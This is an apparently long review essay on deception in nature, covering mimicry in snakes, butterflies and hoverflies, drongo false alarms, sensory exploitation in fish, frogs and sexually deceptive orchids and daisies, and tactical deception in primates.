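A smaller test in Honduras had a less clear result. *The role of sympatry on predator-based selection on coral snake mimicry components* reports that birds attacked the 240 replicas most at the two sites with coral snakes, but attacked replicas with bands or red colouring less often than other replicas. The attack rate at those two sites may be high only because more birds hunted there, which is why the American team compared shares of attacks instead of totals.

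Butterflies allow a test in which the model species is present but varies in abundance. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* describes experiments with artificial butterflies in two countries. In Ecuador, where the model species, *Adelpha iphiclus*, is much more common than its mimic, *Adelpha serpa*, predators spared both equally. In Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common, predators attacked the mimic more readily, so they could evidently tell the two apart. The abundance of mimics there may have made the difference worth noticing, as in the calculation with inspection.

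A mimic can still outnumber its model species. In *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic*, Ries and Mullen (2008) concluded from 29 years of butterfly records that the pipevine swallowtail limits where its mimic, a form of the admiral butterfly *Limenitis arthemis*, can live, even though the swallowtail is rarer. The threshold allows this whenever a mistaken attack harms a predator more than a meal benefits it.

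Behaviour can follow the same pattern. Some tits hiss like a snake when a predator disturbs their nest. *Behavioral snake mimicry in breeding tits* reports that this display was more frequent at sites with more snakes.

### Mimics without their model species

Pfennig and Mullen (2010), in *Mimics without models*, found that the mimic's range extended beyond that of its model species in 10 of 12 North American cases. For example, about 60% of the scarlet kingsnake's range lies outside the eastern coral snake's. This is surprising if mimicry fails outside the model species' range, because mimics should then be rare there.

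The pattern may be harmful to some of these mimics. If they interbreed with mimics from inside the range, they keep receiving genes for the pattern even though selection removes them. The model species may also have disappeared too recently for the mimics to have changed. Other mimics may benefit from their pattern differently, such as through camouflage on certain backgrounds.

Predators may also keep avoiding a pattern that is no longer dangerous. Some birds migrate between areas with and without the model species. Others avoid certain patterns without learning to. Pfennig and Mullen describe inexperienced herons that avoided venomous sea snakes even though their populations never encounter the snakes. A predator that always avoids ringed snakes never discovers that the local ones are harmless. If the avoidance is inherited, it can become less common only as bolder predators eat better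 and leave more offspring, which could take many generations.

This may help explain an odd case in the Sandhills of North Carolina, where nobody has seen a coral snake since 1960. According to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous*, the scarlet kingsnakes there have since become more accurate mimics. As coral snakes grew scarce, predators may have begun to risk attacking less convincing mimics while still avoiding the best ones. If so, the improvement should be temporary.

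### Hoverflies and bumblebees in Norway

The hoverfly *Volucella bombylans* has three colour forms, and biologists usually match each with a different group of bumblebees as its model. Umeh, Sydenham and Patten (2026) tested whether each form follows its own models across Norway in *Do Mimic Hoverflies Spatially Match Their Bumblebee Models?* They used public sightings and data on climate, elevation and land cover to predict where conditions would suit each hoverfly form and bumblebee group. They then compared these distributions and checked which bumblebees best predicted where each form occurred.

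| Hoverfly form | Supposed model species | Overlap with them (0 to 1) | Best predictor of the form's occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-banded | Buff-tailed bumblebee group | 0.90 | Red-tailed group |
| Black and red | Red-tailed bumblebee group | 0.77 | Red-tailed group |
| Brownish | Common carder bee group | 0.53 | No bumblebee group |

Only the black and red form was most closely associated with its supposed model species, and even for that form, some alternatives that included other bumblebees fitted almost as well. Umeh and colleagues suggest that predators generalize across bumblebee patterns, so all the local bumblebees help protect a hoverfly. The limit would then apply to all the mimics and bumblebees together, and one hoverfly form could be common where its own model species is scarce.

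However, the maps are weak evidence for this. Red-tailed bumblebees favour warm places, and the hoverflies may prefer the same climate. The larvae of this hoverfly also live in bumblebee nests, which would keep the two together even without mimicry. And the threshold depends on the number of mimics per bumblebee, which a map of suitable habitat doesn't show. Umeh and colleagues cite earlier work that came closer to measuring this ratio, in which the local proportions of the hoverfly's forms reflected the abundance of some of their supposed model species.

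### Do weakly defended mimics dilute the signal?

A harmless (Batesian) mimic weakens its model species' signal, while a Müllerian mimic with an equally strong defence helps to maintain it. Biologists disagree about mimics with weaker defences. The viceroy, a North American butterfly that resembles the monarch and its relatives, was long a standard example of Batesian mimicry, but it turned out to contain toxic compounds. Pfennig and Mullen say that biologists now regard it as either Müllerian or "quasi-Batesian", a term for a mimic that has some defence but still reduces the protection of a better-defended species.

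The disagreement is about how predators learn. Müller assumed that they need a fixed amount of bad experience before they avoid a pattern. If 100 attacks on strongly defended butterflies are enough, and predators learn half as much from attacking a weakly defended one, then they need about 111 attacks on a mixture of 8,000 strong and 2,000 weak butterflies. Under this assumption, the weak species helps the strong one, which loses about 89 butterflies instead of the 100 it would lose alone.

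But suppose predators never stop attacking entirely, and settle at a rate that depends on how unpleasant the average butterfly is. When each species lives without the other, predators might attack 10% of the strongly defended butterflies they meet and 30% of the weakly defended ones. If the two live together and predators respond to their average unpleasantness, they might attack 14% of both. The weakly defended species then benefits at the other's expense, even though neither is good to eat.

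These figures are invented, and a real experiment would have to measure whether predators attack the strongly defended species more often after a weakly defended lookalike joins it. The answer could differ between places. Pfennig and Mullen note that a species' toxicity can vary, especially if it gets its toxins from its surroundings, so a mimic might be Müllerian in one area and Batesian in another. A hungry predator might also eat a mildly toxic butterfly that a well-fed predator would avoid.

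Dilution can also change which honest species share a signal. Franks and Noble (2003) simulated foul-tasting species in *Batesian mimics influence mimicry ring evolution* and found that they ended up in fewer groups with shared patterns when edible mimics were present. A larger group of honest signallers could presumably support more deceivers.

### Bluffing mantis shrimps

Mantis shrimps defend the cavities they live in by striking intruders with club-like limbs. After they moult, their bodies are soft for four to ten days and they can't strike effectively. Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, summarises a 1983 experiment by Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell, who placed hard-shelled intruders in a small arena with residents of the same genus. Newly moulted residents spread their limbs in a threat display in 15 of 17 trials, compared with 4 of 19 for hard-shelled residents,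 which tended to attack instead. When the display didn't deter the intruder, the soft resident always fled.

If a tenth of residents are soft at any time, these rates imply that nearly a third of displays are bluffs. An intruder that ignored displays would meet about two residents able to hurt it for every soft one. By the threshold rule, attacking would be worthwhile only if the benefit of gaining a cavity were more than about twice the harm of being hit. Unlike mimicry, moulting also keeps bluffers scarce, since no mantis shrimp can stay soft for long.

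Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of contests between mantis shrimps in Panama, where bluffs often drove opponents away. The University of Rochester reports that Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons then showed mathematically that this kind of bluffing can be stable, although biologists had generally expected receivers of the same species to start ignoring threats. A receiver that can't tell weak signallers from strong ones has to respond to the average. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares this to a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, and people still accept the bills but treat each as worth $19.

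### Orchids and sea snakes with several colour forms

If receivers learn about each signal separately, a deceiver can gain by using a signal that few others use. The orchid *Dactylorhiza sambucina* has yellow and purple forms, neither of which offers nectar. A bumblebee that has found several yellow flowers empty tends to try purple ones, so the rarer colour should get more visits per plant. In 2001, Luc Gigord, Mark Macnair and Ann Smithson set out groups of these orchids with different proportions of the two colours, and plants of the rarer colour reproduced better. Studies of natural populations have not always found the same advantage.

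Longer-term evidence comes from harmless turtle-headed sea snakes near Nouméa, New Caledonia, which may be black, banded or in between. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports an 18-year survey of these snakes. More snakes of a given form joined the population, by birth or from elsewhere, in years when that form was unusually rare, and fewer joined when it was unusually common. The counts fit frequency-dependent mimicry well, though they don't by themselves show that predators caused the changes.

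### Drongos that change their alarm calls

A fork-tailed drongo can change its call, unlike an orchid, which can't change colour when bees stop visiting. These African birds follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and warn them of predators. When one of the animals finds a large piece of food, the drongo sometimes gives a false alarm and takes what the animal drops as it flees.

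The threshold rule applies here with the error reversed. Ignoring an alarm saves an animal's meal if the alarm is false, but may kill the animal if it is true. Hurd mentions birds in which about half of alarm calls are false. Even at those odds, fleeing is the better choice if ignoring a true alarm does more harm, on average, than losing the food. Hurd adds that such receivers may be gambling at known odds more than being fooled.

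Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 drongos in the Kalahari Desert and recorded 688 attempted thefts in about 850 hours. Stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight. The population used 51 calls in false alarms, 45 of which imitated other species. Each drongo knew between 9 and 32 of the 51.

To test whether variety helps, the researchers played three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that had been given food. When all three calls were the same, the babblers returned to feeding sooner after the third than after the first. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed alert for as long as before. The result was the same whether the change was from a drongo's own call to an imitation of a starling or the other way round.

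Wild drongos made use of this by varying their calls. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and more often after a failure. Changing after a failure made the next attempt more likely to succeed. The last two results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.045), but the playback experiment supports the explanation. A drongo could do all this with a simple rule, such as changing calls when one stops working, without any idea of what a babbler believes.

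Borrowed alarm calls help a drongo deceive because other animals still give those calls when there is real danger. Suppose babblers hear ten types of alarm call, each given truthfully ten times a day, and a drongo adds 20 false calls a day. If it uses only one type, 67% of the calls of that type are false. If it spreads them evenly over all ten, only 17% of each type are false, so the babblers have much less reason to ignore any of them.

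Flower and colleagues point out that this may not work forever, since targets could get used to every call a drongo knows. Receivers could also judge the caller instead of the call, as Siberian jays seem to do. Neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at a jay group's food. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) reports playback experiments in which breeding jays fled sooner and stayed away longer after warnings from former members of their own group than after warnings from neighbours or strangers. To fool receivers like these, a deceiver would have to disguise its identity as well as change its call.

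## Tests for preferences that existed before the deceptive signal

A drongo's false alarm works because babblers already flee from alarm calls. In sensory exploitation, the receiver's response may have evolved for something unrelated to signalling, such as finding food. The response usually helps the receiver, so selection maintains it, and even a crude new signal that triggers it may work immediately.

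*Choosing a mate in a high predation environment*, a study of fiddler crabs, describes a sensory trap in crickets. A sensory trap is a signal that triggers a response that normally has another function. The male cricket's call is very similar to the high-pitched calls of the bats that hunt these crickets. A female that hears it is startled and vibrates her legs, which shakes the leaf she is standing on, and the male uses the vibrations to find her.

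Some biases may never have had a function. *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference* (Basolo 1996) describes simulations of simple neural networks that evolved to respond to certain patterns. Some responded even more strongly to patterns they had never encountered. A bias like this has no effect until a signal happens to trigger it, and the same could be true of a flaw in a grader.

### Two tests

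A signal that seems to exploit an old preference might have evolved together with that preference. For example, if females that prefer long tails have long-tailed sons, the genes for the tail and the preference can spread together. Or females might benefit from the preference because only healthy males can grow long tails.

Biologists therefore test whether receivers respond to the signal in species that don't have it, and use an evolutionary tree to check whether the response evolved before the signal. They need both tests because a species without the signal may have once had it and lost it, and its response could be left over from that time.

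### Water mites that tremble like prey

Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* hunt by waiting with their front legs raised until they feel the vibrations of a passing copepod, a tiny crustacean. A courting male vibrates his legs at similar frequencies. The female often turns and grabs him, then lets him go unharmed, and he deposits packets of sperm near her. The biologist Heather Proctor found that hungry females were more likely to grab males than well-fed ones, which makes sense if they mistake males for food.

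If so, hunting by vibration should be older than trembling. Proctor tested this in *Sensory exploitation and the evolution of male mating behaviour* by building an evolutionary tree of 13 species from 28 features of their bodies and behaviour, then mapping hunting and courtship onto it. The tree supported the expected order, but it is small.

### Artificial swords

Male swordtails, small freshwater fish from Central America and Mexico, have a long coloured extension, called a sword, on the lower edge of the tail fin. Female green swordtails prefer males with longer swords. To find out whether this preference was older than the sword, Basolo tested females of three related species whose males have no sword.

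Each female chose between two males of her own species. Both males had a plastic extension of the same length surgically attached, so any effect of the surgery or the extra drag applied to both. One extension had a sword's black stripes and yellow centre, and the other was clear. In each of two platyfish species, all six females preferred the male with the coloured sword. In the third species, *Priapella olmecae*, 13 of 14 did.

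The third species matters because biologists disagreed about how platyfish and swordtails, which belong to the same genus, are related. In two of the evolutionary trees that Basolo considered, the sword originated after the platyfish had split off, which would make the preference older than the sword. A third tree, based on three genes, placed the platyfish among the swordtails. The biologists who built it also counted a short, colourless protrusion as a sword, and concluded that the ancestor of the whole genus had one. If they were right, the platyfish preference might be left over from a time when their ancestors had swords. But *Priapella* lies outside the genus in all three trees, and none of its species has a sword or the protrusion. The simplest history is that the preference arose once, before *Priapella* and the swordtail genus separated, and the sword evolved later.

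The preference could still have evolved twice, and not all related fish share it. *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish* (Basolo, 2002) found that females of another relative, *Heterandria bimaculata*, preferred males without swords. So an existing bias can also work against a new signal.

### The dispute over túngara frogs

The túngara frog was for years perhaps the best-known case of sensory exploitation. Males attract females with a whine, to which they can add one or more short "chucks", and females prefer calls with chucks. Michael Ryan and colleagues found that one organ in the frog's inner ear is most sensitive to sounds near the chuck's frequency. The same organ is tuned similarly in *Engystomops coloradorum*, a related species whose males don't chuck. When Ryan and Stanley Rand added chucks to that species' calls, its females preferred the altered calls.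 In 1996 Basolo knew of no other case in which researchers had also traced the bias to a particular sense.

*The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs* (Ron, 2008) repeated the test with more species. Each female sat in the middle of a dark chamber with a speaker at either end. One speaker played a call from a male of her species, and the other played the same call with a single túngara chuck added. The call with the chuck attracted 11 of 20 *Engystomops coloradorum* females, 5 of 19 *Engystomops randi* females and 6 of 19 females of a then-unnamed species.

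Counting earlier experiments, researchers had tested eight species or populations, and females clearly preferred chucks in only the two whose males produce them. Ron concluded that the chuck and the preference had evolved together, and that the ancestor of the whole group probably had neither.

The two results for *Engystomops coloradorum* may differ because Ryan and Rand added three chucks and Ron added one. Three chucks nearly double the energy of the species' call, while one adds 29%. Frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls, so the females in Ryan and Rand's experiment may have been responding to the added energy. That would still be a pre-existing bias, but a much less specific one than a preference for chucks.

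Ron's evidence has gaps too. If 70% of females preferred chucks, a test of 20 females would still miss the preference more than half the time. Ron also had preference data for only half the species in the genus, and when he filled in the missing data at random, he could no longer determine whether the ancestor preferred chucks. But small samples don't easily explain the result for *Engystomops randi*, whose females preferred the plain call (p = 0.041). Most species' plain calls also contain a larger share of high-frequency sound than the túngara frog's call with a chuck, so the tuning of a female's ear doesn't reliably predict which call she will choose.

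Ron's results don't rule out sensory exploitation in one branch of the group, where the preference might still be older than the chuck. But the case for sensory exploitation is much weaker than it looked in the 1990s, and this example shows that the result of the first test can depend heavily on which version of the signal researchers play.

### Attraction and deception

A signal can exploit a preference without deceiving anyone. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception requires a false signal, and it is hard to say what a male swordtail's sword means to a female. In 1998, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed female swordtails altered videos of a courting male. The females found a swordless male as attractive as a sworded one of the same total length. Perhaps the sword makes a male look bigger than he is. This may mislead females if they gain something from choosing bigger males,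 but otherwise the sword is attractive without being deceptive.

A stricter test is whether the receiver would have done better to ignore the signal. The trembling male mite falsely signals food, but the female that grabs him may need his sperm, so she could benefit from responding. In two other cases, the receiver would much more clearly have done better to ignore the signal.

**Fireflies.** In many North American species of the firefly genus *Photinus*, males flash as they fly, and a female on the ground answers after a delay typical of her species. The male flies towards her answer. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, answer with the same timing and eat the males they catch. The entomologist James Lloyd reported in 1975 that *Photuris versicolor* females could attract males of several species and seldom answered more than ten males without catching one.

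A *Photinus* male can't protect himself by ignoring answers, because then he would never mate. Suppose a genuine answer brings him one mating, while a false answer kills him one time in ten. If dying means missing two matings he could have expected, he loses 0.2 matings on average by approaching a false answer. By the threshold rule, he gains by approaching as long as more than a sixth of the answers are genuine. These figures are invented and leave out the time he wastes, but they show how a response can survive frequent deception when an animal that ignores the signal loses so much.

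**Orchids.** According to *Plants, Pollinators and Pheromones* (2025), the naturalist Edith Coleman found in 1927 that only the males of one kind of wasp pollinate Australia's *Cryptostylis* orchids. Males that try to mate with these flowers often release sperm on them, so they waste sperm as well as time. *Genome of the early spider-orchid Ophrys sphegodes provides insights into sexual deception* (2024) notes that sexual deception has evolved independently several times, almost always in orchids.

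Orchids are not much help in working out how such a flower begins, because many imitate a female's appearance, texture and scent all at once, and biologists haven't found weakly deceptive relatives that could stand in for the early stages. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* (2023) describes a partial exception, the Australian orchid *Caladenia robinsonii*, which attracts male insects sexually but is pollinated while they try to feed. Even an incomplete sexual signal may therefore be useful to a flower, if the males it attracts pollinate the flower while doing something else.

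### How a daisy came to imitate flies

The South African daisy *Gorteria diffusa* still has intermediate forms. In roughly the last two million years it has split into 15 forms, all of which rely on one species of bee-fly for pollination. Some have a ring of simple dark spots that guides flies to the nectar. Others have a few raised spots that look like resting flies, and male flies try to mate with these spots.

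Kellenberger, Ponraj and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple gene co-options underlie the rapid evolution of sexually deceptive flowers*, looked for the genes behind these spots. Co-option means an existing gene becomes active in a new part of the body or for a new purpose. The team measured gene activity in young petals from 12 plants of Springbok, a highly deceptive form with spotted and unspotted petals on the same flower, and in spotted petals from 12 plants of Naries, a non-deceptive form. The activity of 526 gene transcripts differed between Springbok's spotted and unspotted petals. Of these, 149 also differed between the spotted petals of the two forms.

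The first change was in colour. The pigment in the spots is reddish, but iron turns it blue. Several genes that plants normally use to move and store iron have different activity in spotted petals, and iron is about seven times as concentrated at the base of the petal as at the tip. The bluish pigment looks greenish black against the orange petal, much like a female fly.

The second change was to where the spots form. A gene called *SPL1* is active in petals that develop spots. When the researchers made it overactive in thale cress, a common laboratory plant, the plants flowered early, so its older role is probably to time the change from growth to flowering. In Springbok, a small RNA molecule shuts *SPL1* down after the first one to four petals have formed. Only those petals get spots, and because successive petals form about 132 degrees apart, the spots look like separate flies instead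 of a ring.

The third change was in texture. The gene *EXPA7* loosens cell walls so that cells can expand. Its close relatives in other plants help root hairs grow, and it is active in *Gorteria*'s own roots. It is also highly active in Springbok's spotted petals, where the cells swell into small raised bumps. Male flies that land on these bumps try to mate with them. *EXPA7* is almost inactive in Springbok's unspotted petals and in the flat spots of Naries.

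The order of these changes comes from the daisy's family tree. The dark colour appears in every form, so it probably evolved before the species itself, followed by the new arrangement and then the bumps. Kellenberger and colleagues suggest that the first two changes attracted more mate-seeking males, which are better pollinators than females because they move around more. The bumps then provoked mating attempts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Deceptive daisy makes fake lady flies*, a male spends around 20 seconds trying to mate with a Springbok spot but only around 9 seconds feeding on a Naries flower, and feeding transfers less pollen.

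This is probably the best reconstruction of the early stages of a deceptive flower's evolution, but parts of it remain uncertain. The team tested some of the genes in thale cress, not in the daisy, so nobody has yet shown that switching off *EXPA7* removes the daisy's bumps. The proposed benefit of each step also needs testing with flies.

Naries is also an awkward comparison. In *Genome Assemblies of the Daisy Gorteria diffusa Elucidate the Molecular-Genomic Basis*, Kellenberger, Delahaie and colleagues (2026) describe it as a form that lost its ancestors' deception. Differences between Naries and Springbok may therefore show what Naries lost rather than what the first deceptive daisies gained. They also report that strong deception evolved twice in *Gorteria*, and only in forms with all three features. Forms that lack either the bumps or the separate spots deceive flies weakly.

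### Why there may be no valley

The drab fly in the valley problem has to give up camouflage before its bands protect it, but *Gorteria* didn't have to give up anything comparable. Its spots already guided flies to nectar, and even the most deceptive forms still offer nectar to both sexes. A slightly more fly-like spot could attract a few extra males while the flower went on feeding its other visitors. Weakly deceptive forms still exist, which suggests that the intermediate stages did well enough to persist, although nobody has compared how many seeds the different forms produce in the same place.

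The individual changes may have been large. Moving a root-hair gene's activity into a petal can alter the texture of a whole spot at once. Because the gene already worked, a way of expanding cells didn't have to evolve from scratch. A large genetic change therefore doesn't imply that the plants would otherwise have had to pass through less fit intermediate forms.

A preference that existed before the signal also doesn't guarantee that the signal was beneficial when it was still small. In *Priapella olmecae*, females spent more time courting with males that had longer artificial swords, so the response rises as the signal grows. But all the swords tested were more than about 2 centimetres long. A 2-millimetre sword might have attracted no extra females, and it could still have made swimming harder or attracted predators.

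Birds avoided wasps before wasp-like flies existed, so in one sense hoverflies also exploit an old response. The first step toward deception is harder when the ancestor has more to lose and the receiver responds to a narrower range of signals. A predator that relies on one feature, such as colour, can be fooled by a crude mimic, much as a male bee-fly can be fooled by a dark spot.

### When the receiver adapts

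Receivers can also evolve in response to deception. Males of some goodeids, freshwater fish from Mexico, have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva, and females respond to it as food. According to *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (2024), the band distracts females from real prey and makes them feed less efficiently, and they have evolved a higher threshold for responding to it.

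Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez compared goodeid species in 2005 and concluded that the band had turned from a trap into an honest signal. Females of species with well-developed bands were less inclined to treat the bands as food, but still found them attractive in a mate. Once females stop snapping at anything yellow, a faint band no longer helps a male much. He needs a conspicuous one, and if that takes a lot of energy to grow or attracts predators, males in poor condition may not be able to sustain it. The band then gives females accurate information about a male's condition, although it began as an imitation of their food.

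This way out depends on whether the receiver can separate the two uses of its response. A female goodeid can stop biting at tails and still eat larvae if she can tell the two apart. A *Photinus* male has a harder problem, because a *Photuris* female imitates the answering flash he needs to find a mate. A male that became too cautious would miss some females of his own species.

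## Observations and experiments on tactical deception in primates

Unlike a female *Photuris* firefly, which inherits her false signal, a baboon can deceive another baboon with an act that it nearly always uses honestly. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) describes a baboon that, while running from an aggressive pursuer, suddenly stood alert and stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they notice a predator or a neighbouring group. The pursuer stopped to look as well and never resumed the chase, although there was nothing to see.

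Whiten and Byrne introduced the term "tactical deception" for cases like this. Their original definition had two conditions that shorter versions leave out. The deceptive use of an act must be rarer than the honest use, and the receiver must be a familiar individual. Members of a primate group recognise each other and remember past encounters, so a monkey that gives false alarms too often will be ignored and may also lose the help of its companions. Whiten and Byrne therefore expected deception to be subtle and rare, so that any one researcher would see only a few cases and hesitate to publish them.

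### Collecting the field records

To find out whether these scattered sightings formed a pattern, Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. They kept all 75 records that they received, including doubtful ones, and added the few published cases they could find. They sorted the records by what the deceiver achieved, which gave 13 kinds of deception in five groups:

| What the deceiver does | Example |
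|---|---|
| Conceals something | A chimpanzee covers his erection with his hands when an older male appears |
| Distracts the receiver | A cornered guenon gives an alarm call, and its pursuers climb into the trees |
| Gives a false impression of itself | A chimpanzee with an injured hand limps only where his rival can see him |
| Uses a third animal against an opponent | A young baboon screams, and an adult male drives away the female it was watching |
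| Diverts an aggressor to a bystander | A macaque attacks a nearby female as a senior male approaches, and the senior male joins in |

Whiten and Byrne observed the young baboon in their own fieldwork. An adult female was feeding where a patch of turf had come loose. The juvenile approached and screamed, although she had not threatened it. The group's only adult male ran towards them, the female retreated, and the juvenile had the food to itself. The same thing happened two minutes later, and again five minutes after that. The third time, the male chased the female for 20 metres and jumped on her.

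Whiten and Byrne had three records of this juvenile, and in each it screamed only when possible helpers were close by but out of sight. A male that could see the female feeding peacefully would have had no reason to attack her. The juvenile may have understood this, or it may have learned only that screaming works when no other adult is in view.

### What an anecdote can establish

People who watch animals for deception tend to notice and remember the cases that look like it. One female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched the antelope he was holding. The theft looks planned, but it could have been a coincidence if she spent most of her time grooming him. Whiten and Byrne suggest working out how likely that coincidence was. If there was only one chance in 1,000 that she would be grooming his chin in any given minute, coincidence seems a poor explanation.

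That calculation can mislead, because researchers who watched males with meat for 1,000 minutes in total should expect to see one such coincidence. To judge the odds, they need to record how often the animals do the same thing honestly, which few observers had done.

An observer can also assume deception when describing the behavior that is supposed to be evidence for it. The primatologist Stuart Altmann reported that female baboons "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they want to touch her infant. Without the word "pretend", his report describes females grooming a mother and then touching her infant. Altmann doubted that experienced mothers were fooled.

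It is even harder to tell what the deceiver understands. The primatologist Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes edging about two metres to a place behind a low rock, where she groomed a young male. The group's leader would often not have tolerated this. From where he sat, the leader could see her back and the top of her head but not her hands or the young male. Whiten and Byrne argue that she was keeping track of what the leader could see, because a simpler rule, such as moving until she couldn't see him, would not explain her position.

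In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied that the female baboon needed only a physical notion of a line of sight. A predator can stay downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey smells. Similarly, a baboon might keep a rock between two animals without thinking about what either one sees.

Whiten and Byrne accepted that no single observation could settle such questions, and they gave more weight to repeated cases, especially when independent observers had seen the same tactic. One contributor had seen the macaque's trick more than 50 times in 27 years. Repetition makes coincidence less likely, but it also gives the animal more chances to learn by trial and error, so it isn't evidence of insight.

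### Neocortex size and diet

Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, used a larger collection of deception records to compare species, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees had unusually many records, while lemurs and their close relatives had none.

In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp (2004) then compared deception rates with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which accounts for most of the extra brain size in monkeys and apes. They studied 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, according to Zimmer (2004) in *Machiavellian Monkeys*.

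They also had to correct for observer effort, because researchers see more deception in species they watch more. In an invented example, 200 studies of one species produce 20 records of deception, and 25 studies of another produce five. The second species has fewer records but twice as many per study. After a similar correction, species with a larger neocortex had higher rates of deception. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

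Byrne and Corp think deception depends on learning quickly in social situations and knowing a lot about other group members, and that neocortex size may limit both. They did not conclude that a large neocortex lets primates infer what others are thinking.

They also saw the result as support for the idea that social life drove primate brain growth, often called the Machiavellian intelligence or social brain hypothesis. However, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, later used a much larger sample and newer evolutionary trees. Once they had accounted for body size and relatedness, diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eating primates had larger brains than leaf-eating ones.

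The two studies measured different things. DeCasien and colleagues measured brain size relative to body size. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, argues that this mainly reflects the energy burden of the brain, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy and a larger body can support more of it. An animal's capacity to learn should depend more on the total number of neurons and the connections between them. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found a similar division. Diet tended to correlate with relative brain size, whereas cognition and social life tended to correlate with absolute brain size and measures of the neocortex.

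This explains part of the disagreement, but it also shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. Deaner and colleagues (2000) had already made this point in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, listing studies that adjusted for size in different ways and supported rival explanations of brain size.

The finding on diet weakens the claim that deceiving companions, or coping with them more generally, made the neocortex large. It doesn't contradict the correlation between deception and neocortex size, since a brain that grew because it helped primates find ripe fruit could also help them learn when to scream to deceive others.

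### How cooperation can favour deception

Deception might depend less on brain size than on how much an animal can gain from it. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) starts from the fact that many animals cooperate only with partners that also cooperate. This keeps out open cheats but rewards those that can hide their cheating.

Their model has three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they pay a cost to conceal this. In each round, helping costs c and gives the partner b, and deceiving costs d. Conditional cooperators still help honest defectors in a share s of rounds, because they make mistakes or lack information. The deceiver's concealment works with probability q. A deceiver therefore receives help in a share q + s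 − qs of its rounds with cooperators, and a rare deceiver can spread among them if

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

McNally and Jackson use b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 in their examples. With these values, two cooperators earn 1 each per round, while a rare honest defector earns only 0.3. Suppose deceiving lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1 per round. If concealment works 80% of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84% of rounds and earns 1.16, so deceivers spread. If it works only half the time, a deceiver earns 0.8 and deceivers disappear.

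In this version of the model, deceivers undermine the cooperation they exploit as they spread. Once everyone is a deceiver, each loses 0.1 per round by hiding and receives nothing in return. Honest defectors avoid that loss, so they take over and cooperation ends.

Deceivers can persist if their success depends on how common they are, as it does for hoverflies. McNally and Jackson suppose that cooperators get better at spotting deception as they meet more of it, and set q equal to the share of the population that does not deceive. With the same numbers, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Each earns 0.35 per round, and a rare honest defector would earn only 0.15. If deceivers became more common, cooperators would catch them more often and the deceivers' share would fall.

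McNally and Jackson therefore predicted that species with more forms of cooperation should deceive more. They scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They compared these scores with records of deception, accounting for evolutionary relationships, research effort and the relative size of the neocortex. More cooperative species had more recorded deception, both among free-ranging animals (p = 0.010) and when they added captive ones (p = 0.005). Relative neocortex size no longer had a significant effect.

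That is weaker evidence against Byrne and Corp's result than it may seem. Among free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of the neocortex was positive but very imprecise, and 24 species is a small sample for separating several influences. Researchers who study coalitions watch social behaviour closely, so they are more likely to notice deception than researchers who study diet. Adjusting for the number of papers on each species only partly corrects for this.

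McNally and Jackson call their comparison initial support because it relies on anecdotes. The records also include many deceptions over food and mates that have little to do with hiding a failure to cooperate. A more precise test would count only deceptions in which an animal gained help, or avoided punishment, by concealing that it had cheated. The model doesn't require deceivers to understand anything, and McNally and Jackson expect deliberate deception to be very rare outside humans.

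### Chimpanzees that hid their knowledge of food

Experimenters can control what each animal has seen, which field observers can rarely do. In a study published in 1974, the psychologist Emil Menzel worked with a group of young chimpanzees in a large outdoor enclosure. He showed one of them where food was hidden, returned her to the group, and then released them all together.

One of these informed chimpanzees, Belle, normally led the others to the food, and most of them got some. But when a dominant male named Rock was there, he took it all. Belle began to wait before uncovering the food, and later she sat on it until Rock left. Rock learned to push her aside and search where she had been sitting. She started sitting further away and moved towards the food only when he looked elsewhere. Rock then sometimes looked away until she moved, then turned round. At times Belle led the group in the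 wrong direction and doubled back while Rock was searching.

In a few trials, Menzel hid a single piece of food some distance from the main pile. Belle led Rock to the single piece and ran to the pile while he was taking it.

Belle may instead have learned each tactic by trial and error. She lost the food whenever Rock followed her to it, and was rewarded with food whenever a delay or detour worked. She still went straight to the food when Rock was absent, so she had not simply become slow or lost interest. But she could have learned to treat Rock's presence as a cue to behave differently, and she had many trials in which to learn this.

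### Competitors that can't see or hear

Later experimenters tried to remove the opportunity for learning. In 2006, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had eight chimpanzees compete with a person who could move food out of their reach. In three new situations, the chimpanzees could approach the food in the person's view or by a hidden route. They preferred the hidden route, and sometimes took a roundabout path to use it.

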